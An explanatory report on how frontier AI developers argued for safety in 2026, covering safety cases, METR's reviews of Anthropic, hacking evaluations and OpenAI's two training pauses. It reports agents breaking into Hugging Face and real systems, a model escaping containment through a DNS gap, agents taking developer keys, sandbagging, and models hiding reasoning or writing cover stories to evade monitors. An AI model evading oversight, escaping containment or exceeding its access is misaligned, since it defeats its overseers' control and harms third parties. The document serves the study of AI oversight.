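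### Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026

Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models. Under its policy, one way to meet this threshold is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

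Doubling the rate of progress is a strict standard, because it means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of computing power.

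The evidence put Anthropic close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress.

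There is good reason to let expectations count towards a trigger, because benchmark scores show how productive research was before the model came out. If a company needs two new models, released four months apart, to confirm that progress has sped up, confirmation will take eight months. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

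The disadvantage is that outsiders can hardly check a forecast they can't see. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, saying it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the models, specify how much acceleration the company expects, or give a date. Anthropic had also revised the threshold as recently as July. A company can use a forecast to trigger a measure early, but it could also use an optimistic forecast to delay one.

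Meeting the threshold requires more measures than ASL-3. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments that use interpretability, and an internal team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. It had launched the security projects by April, so that work had at least a seven-month start. But in November it was still "evaluating the implications" of the announcement, and outsiders could learn little from the filing about what the full set of measures would cost or when it would be finished.

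In 2025, by contrast, both companies had working measures to switch on when they decided to act. Anthropic's 2026 announcement is closer to the start of a project. That could still be early enough, since the project is meant to anticipate future models, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing when the company expects those models.

### Hacking ability in 2026

AI models' progress at hacking shows how little time a developer may get. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into and take over simulated company networks without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed.

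The hardest network was well secured, with no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was still easier than a real attack because the models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network while they worked, and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended.

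The two results were published less than eight months apart, but the useful notice was shorter because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September. A developer that treated success on the small network as its warning would have had about five months before that release. Measures that took seven months to build, as Anthropic's did, would not have been ready until November. To have them ready in September, the developer would have had to start in February, before any model had beaten even the small network.

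Earlier success rates on the hard network gave little warning either. GPT-5.6 Sol never took the network over, while both Astra models always did. A break-in requires many steps, so a model can improve considerably at each one and still fail every time. Counting the steps each model completes would probably give earlier notice than waiting for a success, but it would also produce more false alarms.

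Companies could still apply their faster measures in time. OpenAI had stronger refusals and restricted access for security work in place when it released Astra. But those measures protect against outside users, and a model rated Critical also needs protection during development. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between the April result and Astra's release, and OpenAI rewrote its containment rules only afterwards.

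## How do developers argue that the measures are enough?

Once its measures are running, a developer has to decide whether they reduce the danger enough to go ahead. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now try to decide this with some form of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. In a safety case, people have to state their assumptions, so that others can find any that are wrong.

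### A short safety case

Take an AI agent that makes a company's training code run faster. The company wants to claim that for the next three months, the agent will not get a copy of a model's weights out of the building. Its case might have four parts:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read the weights | A list of its permissions, and a week of failed attempts by a security team to exceed them | A service that the agent shares with a system that can read them |
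| If it could read them, copying them out would take 23 days | Measurements of the limit on outgoing data | A route that the limit doesn't cover |
| A monitor would notice the copying within a day | Trials in which staff disguised similar transfers in many ways | A disguise that nobody tried |
| Staff would stop it within another day | Unannounced drills | A real alarm that arrives among a hundred false ones |

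The main claim holds if the first sub-claim is true, or if the other three are all true. So the case can still hold if one of these two lines of argument fails, unless a single cause makes both fail. For example, an engineer's stolen password might let the agent both read the weights and switch off the monitor. A reviewer would do well to look for such causes before checking the details of any one test.

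The claim is deliberately narrow, because nobody could check a claim that the agent is simply "safe". It doesn't cover whether the agent will sabotage the code it is working on, and it expires after three months, or sooner if the company replaces the model or gives the agent a new tool.

### Two kinds of misuse case

Shah and colleagues describe two ways to argue that people won't be able to misuse a model. One is an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model couldn't give an attacker much help even without safeguards. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack, sets a score below which severe harm is implausible, and shows that the model scores lower.

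An inability case requires no safety measures. It stops holding when a new model passes the chosen score, or earlier if somebody finds a better way to prompt the old one. The leading developers can still make this case for some dangers and for their smaller models. They can't make it for hacking any more, since OpenAI rates its best models "Critical", and Anthropic stopped relying on an inability case for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4.

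In a red-teamed case, the developer concedes that the model has the dangerous ability and argues that attackers can't reach it. In what Shah and colleagues call the naive version, the developer reasons that if the company's own testers can't cause a harmless stand-in for the real damage, outsiders can't cause the damage. But an outsider may try much harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues would give the testers advantages that a real attacker lacks, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, or safeguards set to a looser threshold. They would also keep the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

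Developers can make part of this case today, and Anthropic's classifier tests are the best public example. That part stops holding whenever someone finds a new jailbreak, which the developer may not hear about. It also depends on the safeguards actually running, because attacking a classifier measures its strength only on the requests it checks. A security writer's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

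### Four kinds of misalignment case

For misalignment, the developer can argue from inability, supervision, training incentives or an understanding of the model's internals. The inability argument is the same as before, except that it concerns whether the model could cause severe harm on its own initiative. Developers have mainly relied on this argument so far, but it is becoming weaker.

In a supervision case, the developer accepts that the model may try to cause harm and relies on the monitors, permissions and sandboxes around it to prevent that. To get evidence, the developer has people or other models play a misaligned agent and counts how often they succeed. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind will probably use arguments of this kind in the medium term to show that Gemini is safe, at least with respect to misalignment and for use inside the company.

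The trials are informative only while the stand-ins are at least as good at evading supervision as the real model would be. Once the model is clearly better, the case no longer holds, even if the monitors succeeded in every recorded trial. In early 2026, monitors were already failing some trials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to an advocacy newsletter, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that relatively simple techniques could defeat the monitoring. Developers can therefore make a supervision case now for agents with modest permissions, but the case is much weaker for agents with access to anything irreplaceable.

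In an incentives case, the developer argues that nothing in training would have taught the model a harmful goal. Shah gave Wiblin an informal version of this argument. Developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most, so the natural prediction is that models learn to seek short-term reward rather than develop goals that span years. This argument weakens as developers train on longer tasks. It also doesn't rule out harm from short-term goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly seeking information about their scores.

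A proper incentives case requires a developer to know what its training rewarded, and companies sometimes find out late. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through disclosures that grading had put pressure on written reasoning and that a production run had trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Nobody can make a complete incentives case today, but methods such as debate would support this kind of case if they improved.

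The last kind of case would rest on examining the network and showing that it contains no harmful goal. The developer would need a method that had reliably found such goals in models where researchers had planted them. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet trust its tools to serve as the main defence, so developers can't make this case yet. It is appealing because a good enough method might keep working as models became cleverer, though the developer would have to examine every new model.

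### How an inability case expires

To deceive its developer, a model has to work out when anyone is watching and understand its circumstances well enough to act on them. A DeepMind team, Phuong and colleagues (2025), built tests for these abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Five tests measured stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven measured situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and how it is being used.

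The argument is that a model needs both skills to covertly cause severe harm, and that a model skilled enough to do this would pass the tests. A model that fails the tests is therefore almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. In May 2025, none of the frontier models that the team tested showed worrying levels of either skill.

DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, released six months later in November 2025, gave stealth results much like those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The safety case requires a model to lack only one of the two skills, so it could still rely on the model's lack of stealth, though with less backup from situational awareness.

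High situational awareness also makes a low stealth score harder to interpret. Failing a test is evidence of inability only if the model tried, and a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To rule that out, the developer needs some other reason to believe that the model is cooperating, so the safety argument no longer depends on inability alone.

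Tests of general ability can also become too easy to show the limits of a model. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, but did not find one. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement on trends, a few visible mistakes and a little information from Anthropic.

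For Claude Mythos 5.1, released three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. When public tests can no longer measure a model's limits, outsiders depend more on the company for evidence of those limits.

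According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR concluded in its pilot assessment that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start running without human knowledge or permission, and that this had not been true six months earlier. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overreached or deceived the people they worked for.

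### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of this kind, starting with a trial run on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by these models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on the models' limited abilities in its assessment.

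Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026 also covered research automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the evidence in that part did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a type of survey that METR's research had shown to be hard to calibrate, and it had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. The argument also applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

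Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and describes the situation on 15 July. Its part on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. The argument consists of eight claims. In plain words, the central ones are:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harmful things covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
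- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- Unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts will probably do little harm.
- If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other barriers would be likely to stop it when the misalignment was known or limited to some contexts, and "somewhat likely" to stop it when the misalignment was unknown and general.

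The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that nobody is likely to have planted misalignment on purpose. Each of DeepMind's kinds of case has its own claim in this structure, except understanding of the internals.

The claim about unknown, general misalignment rests on four arguments. Earlier Claude models did not turn out to have it. Experience with training processes that Anthropic designed adversarially suggests it is somewhat unlikely. The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to produce it. And the company's alignment assessment of the finished models found no sign of it. Several moderately good arguments can together justify a strong conclusion, but only if they could fail separately, and these overlap. If Anthropic's audits can miss a well-hidden goal, then the finding that earlier models lacked such misalignment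 is weaker evidence, because it came from similar audits.

Invented numbers for three of the claims can illustrate how much the argument depends on each. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert abilities, a 2% chance that it has severe general misalignment, and a 40% chance that the barriers would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.08%. If a later model certainly had the covert abilities, the same calculation would give 0.8%.

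But the other two numbers would rise too, because a model that is good at acting covertly is also better at passing an alignment assessment and getting past monitors. If the assessment then justified an estimate no lower than 10% for misalignment, and the barriers failed 80% of the time, the risk would be 8%, a hundred times the original figure. On these numbers, the argument depends on the claim about ability far more than its one line in the list suggests.

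Anthropic seems aware of this and states four limitations. Its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. They may also have a kind of context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than expected. The company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

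### METR's review of the argument

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

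Two of their criticisms apply beyond this report. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. An argument that would have reached the same conclusion even if the risk were higher provides little reassurance. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

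METR (2026) had already raised the first of these worries in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. The problem was still unresolved seven months and several models later.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions. The two largely agree on where the argument is weak, and Anthropic's own list of limitations includes much the same weaknesses. They disagree about how well the rest of the argument would hold up if models were no longer limited by their abilities, which matters more for the next model than for those in the report.

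### Incidents as evidence against a case

Some of the best tests of a safety argument are unplanned incidents, such as the one Anthropic investigated in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a hacking exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

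Four other cases came from Anthropic's own testing. The company reported three in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In each, Claude believed it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet and it broke into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth case among these in August while gathering material for METR. They then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

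The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model in February without knowing about the incident, although its own logs had recorded it. The incident would probably not have changed a conclusion about catastrophe, but it would have belonged in the evidence.

A developer also has some freedom in deciding what an incident means. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz summarised. The company later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it continued once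 there were signs that the targets were real, if it noticed them. It is therefore useful to write down what would count against a claim before anyone has an incident to explain.

### Can outsiders check the case?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

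The reviews are some evidence against the worry about ties, because METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in public that its arguments were inadequate. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publicly criticize a safety case but can't stop a release.

METR's access has at least improved. The October review was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October, six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can still redact confidential details, as it did heavily in November.

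### OpenAI's safety cases

In November 2026, OpenAI made safety cases part of its rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, alongside the reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to public release.

Developers have to change their argument at each stage because the measures change. During research, the argument has to rest almost entirely on supervision, so they have to show that the sandbox contains the model, the monitors work and somebody can stop the job. For internal use, evidence about the model's alignment has to replace much of the argument that it is isolated. For public release, the argument also has to cover misuse. The replay test that OpenAI ran on its new safeguards would suit internal use, but it used only a small set of cases, all of them kinds of misbehaviour that staff already knew about.

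The requirement covers more models than OpenAI's arrangements for complying with the law. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains those arrangements, applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, when the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 involved research models, so extending the argument to them is an improvement.

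Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide whether a case is good enough. They accept or reject recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. These leaders are also responsible for launching the product, which gives them a conflict of interest. A written case doesn't remove that conflict, but it does leave a record of what they knew.

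### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require developers to explain their safety measures, but the requirements differ. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

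Those developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. For models they use internally, they send summaries of the risks to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

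SB 53 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or require an official to approve the company's argument. A company could comply while publishing a weak argument, as long as it made no false or misleading statements and did what it promised in its framework. The law's main effect is to let critics read the argument, except for whatever the company redacts.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code is the standard way to show that they have. A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, justifying its view that the risks are acceptable and explaining its safety margin. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is the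 information in the last column of the table at the start of this section. Few published AI safety arguments have provided this so directly. The reports normally stay confidential, so the public learns less from them than from California's disclosures.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework calls for updates when a model's abilities change materially and a formal review at least every 12 months. At the pace that AI models improved at hacking in 2026, a case updated only at the annual review would be badly out of date by then. The developer will therefore have to rely mostly on the rule about material changes, which depends on the developer noticing them.

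Neither system has anything like an established profession of AI auditors yet. OpenAI has backed two California bills meant to help, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors.

### From hours of effort to a chance of harm

The biggest gap in all these arguments is in the last step. Red-teaming shows how hard it is to make a safeguard fail, but developers need to know how likely severe harm is, and there is no accepted method for estimating that from red-teaming results. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the gap for misuse and ask for more research on it.

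Attackers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's second-generation classifiers without a complete success. If successes come at random at a steady rate, this result is reasonably compatible with any rate up to about 3 ÷ 1,700, or one every 570 hours. (At a higher rate, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%.) Five people working full time would put in 570 hours in under three weeks. The true average time between successes could be a hundred times longer, but the test can't establish that, and real attackers may be more or less skilled than the volunteers.

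Even a precise answer would be only one part of the sum. The others concern the attackers themselves, as in this example with invented ranges:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that make a serious attempt each year | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the model's help then leads to severe harm that would not otherwise have happened | 1% | 20% |
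| Expected severe harms a year | 0.0005 | 2 |

The low estimates imply one disaster every 2,000 years, and the high ones imply two a year. Red-teaming can help estimate only the second row. Even if it gave an exact figure for that row, the highest and lowest totals would still differ by a factor of 400. Intelligence agencies, criminologists and biologists would have to narrow the other rows, and much of what they know is secret.

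Other industries manage this step because they can measure failure rates. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate the overall rate from the way the parts fit together. This works because mechanical failures aren't deliberately timed. An attacker can wait until a backup is out of service, and a misaligned model might do the same.

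There is even less data on misalignment. Developers have no count of misaligned frontier models from which to estimate how often training produces one, and no catastrophe to learn from. Large samples help less than their size suggests, because a misaligned model would wait for a situation in which it could do catastrophic damage and had reason to think it would succeed. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contain very few such situations.

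Developers can still use the evidence they have to compare options. If one version of a classifier withstands ten times as much effort as another, it is very probably safer, whatever the absolute risk. They can also choose the highest risk they would accept and work out what would have to be true for the real risk to be lower. With the high estimates for the other two rows, the measures would have to stop 399 of every 400 serious groups to keep expected harms to one in a hundred years. No published red-teaming result comes close to showing that, so a developer who claims to meet this limit would have to argue that there are few such groups or that the model's help is rarely what lets them succeed.

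## What happens when the measures are no longer enough?

In a 2026 forum discussion of the DeepMind paper, a critic objected that a set of measures without contingencies is an approach, not a plan, because a plan would list the main ways things could go wrong and address each one. For example, Shah and colleagues discuss amplified oversight at length but don't estimate how likely that research is to fail or come too late. The critic also asked what DeepMind would do in that case, and whether it would still be possible to aim for a pause in AI development.

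Rohin Shah, who apparently wrote the reply, largely agreed with this reading. He almost never calls the paper a plan, mostly because people in AGI safety have given the word a special meaning that makes it useless to him. Outside that field, he argued, nobody expects a plan to include an estimate of its chance of failure. He guessed that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had no long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked.

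The critic checked and found no such contingency. But anyone could see that if the Baruch Plan failed, the world would go back to a nuclear arms race. The critic had little idea what Shah or DeepMind thought should happen if amplified oversight failed, and argued that people need to know this before they can decide whether to let the company go ahead.

The demand is older than the paper. After OpenAI published its approach to alignment research in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares praised the company for stating its plan, although they disagreed with it. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to state their plans too, and to give a branching plan if there were crucial uncertainties.

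In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah wrote that if he has a plan, it is to keep forecasting AI abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. In his experience, detailed roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years of research, but not large and novel ones. He accepts that methods tested on AI systems too weak to take over will eventually have to work on systems that could, but he considers that step much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence.

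This is a good reason not to write detailed instructions for distant problems, but a weaker reason not to plan for the failure of amplified oversight, which DeepMind already expects to depend on. Such a plan can also be short. The company could say, for instance, that if AI-assisted judges miss more than a certain share of planted errors, it will not train a more capable model until some method passes the same test.

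An example with invented numbers shows how much such a rule could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that amplified oversight fails, and that the company would notice in time in 80% of those cases. If the company always stops when it notices, the chance that it carries on with failed oversight is 6% (0.3 × 0.2). If it stops only half the time, the chance is 18%. The oversight works equally well in both scenarios, so an outsider who knows only how well it works can't tell whether the risk is 6% or 18%.

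### Rules for stopping

Stopping development requires less new research than any other fallback, so it can reasonably be considered an anytime measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies share commitments to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before the right measures are ready.

Stopping work is now technically quick, since OpenAI can halt a research job in 35 seconds, but deciding to stop is harder. Mowshowitz wants somebody to settle in advance who may press the alarm button, and he calls for firm commitments to use it, including inside companies like Google. A usable rule would also specify what triggers the stop, which work it covers, and what has to be true before that work starts again.

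OpenAI's August rules settle most of this for a single job. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitors are designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. A job could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, but the default is sensible because staff must pause the run if they are still unsure.

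OpenAI's leaders have the final say on safeguards. To decide whether to halt a whole research programme, they would have to weigh a vague danger against an obvious delay, and they would have no deadline for deciding.

A pause also has to last long enough for somebody to build the missing measure. In the earlier invented example with a danger level of 190, suppose a developer began work in November 2026 on a measure that takes nine months to build. With progress at double the old pace, it would finish about two months too late. A two-month pause would close the gap if work on the measure continued and nobody else reached 190 first. But thieves could still steal the weights of existing models during the pause, and a misaligned model that staff use every day could still cause harm unless the pause covered its use.

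Delay also has downsides for safety. Willison (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on the need for powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. A long pause would delay that help for defenders. Pachocki added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead no matter what "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

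### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. The causes were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Right after the attack, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then went through the other jobs one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

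During the slowdown, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced systems' permanent access rights, and attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. When it made the announcement, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first, which makes sense because a complete stop would also halt the research needed to end it.

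The second pause came after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The model had been working on a search task with an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it reached the internet through a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

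Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one, the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

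A developer can also use a safety case to decide when to stop, if the safety case states its assumptions. OpenAI's explanation of the second pause, for example, identifies the assumption that failed. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitors did raise the alarm. OpenAI then made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed this gap and on doing more red-teaming.

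On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's frontier training now runs without access to the live internet. OpenAI did not publish its account of the new containment until 23 October, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the company had met its own conditions when training restarted.

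Some people had already raised this problem in August. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that online commenters saw OpenAI's hardening and red-teaming as close to a black box. Others suspected the pause was marketing, or worried that companies would learn to blame safety when a training run was going badly. OpenAI was under commercial pressure, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, an operating loss of $12.3 billion and some disappointed shareholders. That pressure made a real pause more expensive, so pausing is some evidence that OpenAI was sincere. But the same pressure also gave the company a reason to find a flattering explanation for any delay.

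Both pauses seem to have been real, and they show that a leading developer can stop for a short time and survive. But two weeks is enough only for faults that engineers already know how to fix, such as a gap in a filter. Anthropic's stronger protections for its weights took at least seven months to build. If a developer found that it could no longer judge its models' work, it might not know what to build. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

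### Doubts among staff

More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for their monitors.

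Some of the staff thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell access only to particular products built on them, for example in science or mathematics.

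OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was expensive, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Its spokesperson also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

That last point is important because keeping a model internal affects the two main dangers differently. The public can't misuse a model that hasn't been released, but a misaligned model may be more dangerous inside the company, where it has more permissions. The models that attacked Hugging Face and escaped in September had not been released. A company that keeps a model internal therefore still has to justify running it at all.

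The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most of the staff think. Worried employees may also be overrepresented, since they have more reason to speak to a journalist. But their account fits what senior people have said publicly. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The same month, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down.

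### Binding commitments or expert oversight?

If employees doubt that their leaders will stop when they should, one remedy is to have the leaders commit beforehand to a written rule about when to stop. The commitment would be easiest to make while nobody knows which product it will delay. Staff and outsiders could then hold the company to the rule without first winning an argument about how dangerous a particular model is.

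Shah is sceptical of such promises. He told Wiblin that he understands a commitment to mean writing down what a company will do and ruling out a change of mind, like "tying yourself to the mast". But views about which actions are best change as research advances. He gave the example of putting alignment research into pretraining data, on which opinion has reversed. A company that had promised to add it would now be making its models less safe to keep its word.

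His other objection is that companies' commitments don't really bind them, because a company can usually change a policy it wrote itself. About a week before Anthropic switched on its new security measures, for instance, it narrowed the set of insiders those measures had to stop.

Shah would rather see people build expert oversight. Presumably, qualified people would judge a developer's decisions by the best current evidence instead of checking them against an old promise. They could respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the company wrote its rules, and excuse the company from a measure that had turned out to be useless. But they would need access to confidential evidence and enough authority to make a difference. METR now has a good deal of that access at Anthropic but almost no authority.

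Shah's example is a stronger argument against promising to use a particular technique than against promising to stop. "We will add this data" becomes a bad rule when opinion about the data changes, but "We will not train a stronger model until we can protect this one" doesn't depend on any single technique. The promise to stop can still go out of date if the company misjudged what protection would require, but the usual result is an unnecessary delay.

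The two ideas also work well together. A developer could commit to stopping when a certain warning appears and give outside experts the power to lift the stop. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has this structure on a small scale, except that the people who can lift the stop all work for OpenAI. If outside experts held that power, a developer could still change its methods as research advanced, but it couldn't decide alone that a warning no longer counted.

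### Why one developer's restraint may achieve little

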